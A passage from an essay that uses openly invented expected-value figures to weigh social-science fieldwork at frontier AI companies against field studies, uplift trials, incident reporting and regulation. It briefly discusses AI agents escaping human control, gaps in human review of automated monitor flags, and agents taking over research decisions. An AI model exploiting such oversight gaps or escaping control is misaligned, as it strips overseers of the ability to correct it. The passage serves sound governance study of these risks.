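Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A finding is relevant only if it bears on a decision that someone, such as a manager, employee, regulator or court, still has to make. A study of whether the AI safety community resembles a cult could be fascinating and still score close to zero for relevance.

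Suppose two researchers want to spend two years at one company, studying who has the authority to stop a dangerous test. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, and a better rule about stopping tests at this company would remove one five-hundredth of it, or 0.01 percentage points. The researchers have a 30 per cent chance of getting access. If they do, they have a 50 per cent chance of a relevant finding, and then there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody acts on it. The chance of all three is 1.5 per cent, so the study would reduce the risk by an average of 0.00015 percentage points, or 1.5 in a million.

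If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 12,000 lives for the cost of two salaries. Almost any work on AI risk looks like an excellent return when its effect is multiplied by 8 billion, so the estimate is useful only for comparing one project with another.

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make one factor more important than the rest. They differ in how unsure we are about them:

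| Factor (invented figures) | Low | Middle | High | Benefit if only this factor changes, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 to 3 |
| Relevant finding | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.75 to 2.25 |
| Someone acts on it | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.3 to 6 |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.15 to 15 |

The result depends most on how much risk the research removes, because reasonable estimates of that figure could differ by a factor of a hundred. The figure depends on whether the danger comes mainly from how companies behave or from technical problems that even a careful company could not overcome, and fieldwork will not settle which. Researchers can still raise the figure by studying a more important decision, such as whether to let AI agents approve a release.

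Researchers have more control over the next factor, the chance that someone acts on the finding. Before they start, they can ask who would use the answer, what that person could change, and how soon that person would need it.

The factors also depend on one another. An open, careful company might let researchers in half the time and act on a fifth of their relevant findings, but have only 0.005 percentage points of risk left to remove. A secretive, careless company might let them in a tenth of the time and act on one relevant finding in fifty, but have 0.05 points to remove. If a study has a 50 per cent chance of a relevant finding at either company, a proposed study would reduce risk by an expected 2.5 in a million at the careful company and 0.5 in a million at the careless one. Researchers who go wherever they are welcome will therefore tend to study the companies with the least risk to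 remove. Averaging each factor across the two companies and multiplying the averages would overestimate the benefit threefold.

The model leaves out the possibility that someone else would have found the same thing. If a journalist or METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting it in time anyway, the study should get only 40 per cent of the credit.

### What else could the same people do?

Field studies of deployed systems, human trials, incident reporting and the design of regulation all need some of the same skills. The next table gives invented figures for a project of similar cost in each area. "Access" means getting the people or data the project needs. The last column shows how much risk each project would have to remove, if it succeeded, to match the developer study.

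| Project (invented figures) | Access | Relevant finding | Someone acts | All three | Risk to remove, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of one developer | 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.01 |
| Field study of deployed systems | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 0.0025 |
| Human trial of misuse or manipulation | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% | 0.0019 |
| Incident reporting scheme | 25% | 60% | 20% | 3% | 0.005 |
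| Design of regulation | 100% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.025 |

Researchers who study how organisations use AI can choose among thousands of field sites, so one refusal doesn't end the project. Some of these sites, such as critical infrastructure organisations, matter for severe risk. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people in these organisations about "shadow AI", meaning informal use of AI at work. The interviews covered how aware the organisation was of such use, how severe the risk seemed and what controls existed. If an electricity company learned that its engineers were pasting network plans into a chatbot, it could forbid this within a week.

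But the change would protect only that company and its customers, while a fault in a frontier model can affect everyone who uses it. A good study of a developer could plausibly remove more than four times as much catastrophic risk, which is what the table requires. Access can also be harder to get than the number of sites suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outside researchers will probably need protection from legal liability before they can get purpose-built access to deployed models, and will otherwise have to rely on public-private partnerships.

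**Human trials.** In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a task with or without an AI model, and researchers compare the results to measure how much the model helps. A trial might test whether a model helps beginners get further with a step in laboratory biology, or whether a chatbot can talk people into a bad decision.

Trials can influence decisions unusually directly. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model significantly worsens an existing danger, such as the making of biological weapons, so the company already has a rule for acting on the result of a good trial. No equivalent rule covers an ethnographer's finding that staff don't like to raise objections. But a trial can't show whether the company will obey its rule when the result is inconvenient, and it is little help with the risk that agents escape human control while working inside a laboratory. A trial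 would still match the developer study if it removed about a fifth as much risk, and for biological weapons it might well remove more than that.

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have an anonymous, no-fault reporting scheme like the one American pilots use. Social scientists could design the form, interview the people who report and work out which incidents have a common cause. With enough reports, they could count how often each kind of incident happens across the industry, which an ethnographer at one company can't do.

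The figure for access is low because a reporting scheme needs either the companies' cooperation or a law. People also report only what strikes them as odd. NASA's staff had stopped treating falling foam as a danger before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, so they might not have reported it on a form asking about dangers. An ethnographer could find out what staff no longer think worth mentioning, and a question about it could then be added to everyone's form.

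**Regulation.** People who design regulation can work from public documents without anyone's permission, but most of their proposals never become law. Those that do also bind companies that would never let a researcher in. One proposal is compulsory insurance against catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures as a condition of cover, taking over part of the regulator's job.

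In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a compulsory study of developers. They examine the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, dividing the research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They want a US government task force to quickly write a reporting standard so that officials could see how much of the reviewing and decision-making each company has handed to agents. Companies currently publish such figures when they like and measure them in their own ways.

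Work on regulation would match the developer study if the regulation removed two and a half times as much risk as a change at one company. That doesn't seem hard for a rule that covers every leading company, so on these figures regulation is the alternative most likely to be a better use of a researcher's time than the developer study. This conclusion depends heavily on the 2 per cent chance of adoption, which I invented and which a scandal or an election could quickly change.

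The projects are also more connected than they appear in the table. An insurer can't set a sensible premium without knowing which habits make an accident more likely, and officials can't write a useful reporting standard without knowing where in a company decisions are made. Insurers or officials would already want a developer study that supplied either piece of information, so its chance of leading to action might be several times higher than 10 per cent.

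### Do AI researchers want this kind of evidence?

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research with people in general, including interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork. Most of this research is on users and others whom AI affects, so the results give only some idea of how safety researchers would receive studies of developers.

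The researchers classed themselves as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative (10, mainly philosophers). In every group, people thought research with people should play a larger part in their work than it did. They also preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies. When Bo and colleagues asked what held them back, lack of time scored highest, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of money (2.3) and participants (1.8).

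The interviewees explained why. One lost a grant and had to drop a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000, presumably excluding salaries. A third said fieldwork might take ten times as long as other work and still cover fewer people. Some students' supervisors discouraged this kind of research, and one student was fitting social questions into a doctorate while making it look like ordinary AI research.

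Technical researchers valued research involving people less than sociotechnical researchers did. Respondents rated the usefulness of different methods on a five-point scale for four risks: fading programming skills, the loss of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. Bo and colleagues estimate that sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than methods without them for a serious risk that is already present. The gap was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. Subtracting both leaves a gap of 0.09 points, so the estimate implies that technical researchers would rate the two kinds of method almost equally for a serious future risk.

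One method the survey listed for the extinction scenario was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI about times when it behaved worryingly. This was the survey's closest item to a study of developers, though it was mainly about how the systems behaved. Bo and colleagues don't report the item's score separately.

Some of the resistance is justified. A policy manager called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Others pointed out that companies update models faster than anyone can recruit volunteers to test them. Other resistance seems to come from unfamiliarity. One technical researcher, for example, suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered the usual complaint about small samples by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if you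 ask the right questions. This is especially true when only ten people were present at the events being studied.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry. People who agreed to an interview probably liked this kind of research already, and everyone on the research team does it themselves. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the heads of frontier safety teams would do with an ethnographer's report. It suggests, though, that technical readers would take a report more seriously if it included some counts than if it contained only stories.

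### Doesn't competition decide everything?

If every company has to race, it may not matter what its staff believe or how well they run their meetings. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition could push the laboratories into a "race to the bottom" even if none of them intends it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a start-up that falls short of the growth it promised can lose its investors.

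This objection is strong against studies meant to persuade one company to stop training larger models, but much weaker against studies of decisions that barely affect a company's competitive position. OpenAI's on-call staff could have paused the June hacking test overnight without losing any ground to Google. They let it run for some other reason, which an observer might have discovered. Even where competition matters, it influences decisions through what managers believe about their rivals, and managers can be wrong about how far ahead a rival is.

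But precautions that cause little delay now may cause proportionally more as AI agents get faster. Suppose a piece of research takes ten days, one of which goes on human review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once agents can do the other nine days' work in one, skipping it saves half. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to remove people from one step after another, and they cite a report from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. The competition objection will therefore get stronger as agents get faster, and a company is more likely to keep a safeguard if it commits to it before then.

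### Is fieldwork too slow?

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that people in AI safety who expect human-level AI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." An ethnographic study could take more than two years. An ethnographer who started negotiating access to a company in January 2027 might get in by July, spend a year there and another year writing, and publish in July 2029. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

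If the companies are right, a conventional ethnography would describe an organisation that no longer makes its own decisions. They may be wrong, since they have reasons to sound confident and forecasts of this kind often prove too early. In the model, a 40 per cent chance that the findings arrive in time would cut the benefit by 60 per cent. That loss is serious, but smaller than our uncertainty about how much risk the research would remove. The alternatives also face delays. A law can take years to pass, and a company may have replaced an AI model by the time a human trial of it is published.

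Researchers can also work faster, since interviewing people who have just made a decision takes only weeks. The findings are somewhat shallower, because an interviewer who stays for a week mostly hears what people choose to say.

The short time left is also a reason to begin. People still make the final decisions about releases, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but they have already handed over most of the checking. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Staff may have decided that 50 was enough, or the number may have shrunk as the workload grew, without anyone deciding. An observer could find out which happened and watch staff decide what to hand over next. Those decisions may be very hard to reverse, and researchers can observe them only as they happen.

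### Ignored or exploited

A company may ignore what it reads, as NASA seems to have done with Vaughan's book until it lost a second shuttle. The 10 per cent in the model already allows for much of this. Researchers can improve their chances of influencing a company by writing for people with power over it, such as insurers, courts or its own staff.

A company could also adopt a recommendation without becoming safer. Barkett and colleagues stress that organisations drift even while people follow the rules, so adding another rule may not help. For example, if an ethnographer reports that staff are afraid to object, managers might add a box for objections to the launch form, but those staff will still be too afraid to fill it in.

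Exploitation is worse than neglect because it can make the study harmful. Managers could use an account of dissent to identify the dissenters. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for research that includes people only superficially, to look valid, and a company could similarly use a friendly ethnography to look open. Suppose that after a relevant finding there is a 10 per cent chance that the study removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, and a 10 per cent chance that it adds 0.005 points by reassuring people who should have worried. The expected benefit is then half what it would be without the false reassurance. If the chance of false reassurance were 20 per cent, the expected benefit would be zero.

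This objection is strongest against studies that depend on the company's goodwill. Observers in these studies may also be slow to notice that they have adopted the company's point of view. Researchers who can't get the right to publish unwelcome findings would often do better to interview former staff.

### Improve the industry or resist it?

Some critics don't want AI companies to become better at what they do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the answer "No" to everyone who asks whether to work at a frontier laboratory, because such laboratories mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer and none of them is on course to make those machines safe. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a similar argument. 80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply, saying that for some readers a job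 at a laboratory could be the best step, even if the job is outside safety.

Both sides were arguing about employees. A researcher who studies a company doesn't make its models more capable, but could still help it by solving its management problems and adding a university's credibility to its reputation. Someone who thinks no company can build this technology safely should expect better management to remove hardly any risk, and so should consider two years of such research a waste, however good the access.

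The same person might still want the research to inform a different decision. Evidence that a company ignored its own safety warnings could persuade a legislature to halt a kind of training, or staff to refuse to do it. Gusterson, the former anti-nuclear campaigner, studied weapons designers without helping them design better weapons. A critic can also work from court records, interviews and leaks without accepting access from the company.

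Resistance to AI development, like any other work, has to be judged by whether it reduces catastrophic risk. In May 2024 Tech Policy Press judged that the open letter calling for a moratorium had got headlines but done nothing to slow the companies down. Campaigners have had more support since the incidents of 2026, including from many of the companies' employees. But they still need to know who inside the industry could stop it, and what has kept those people from doing so.
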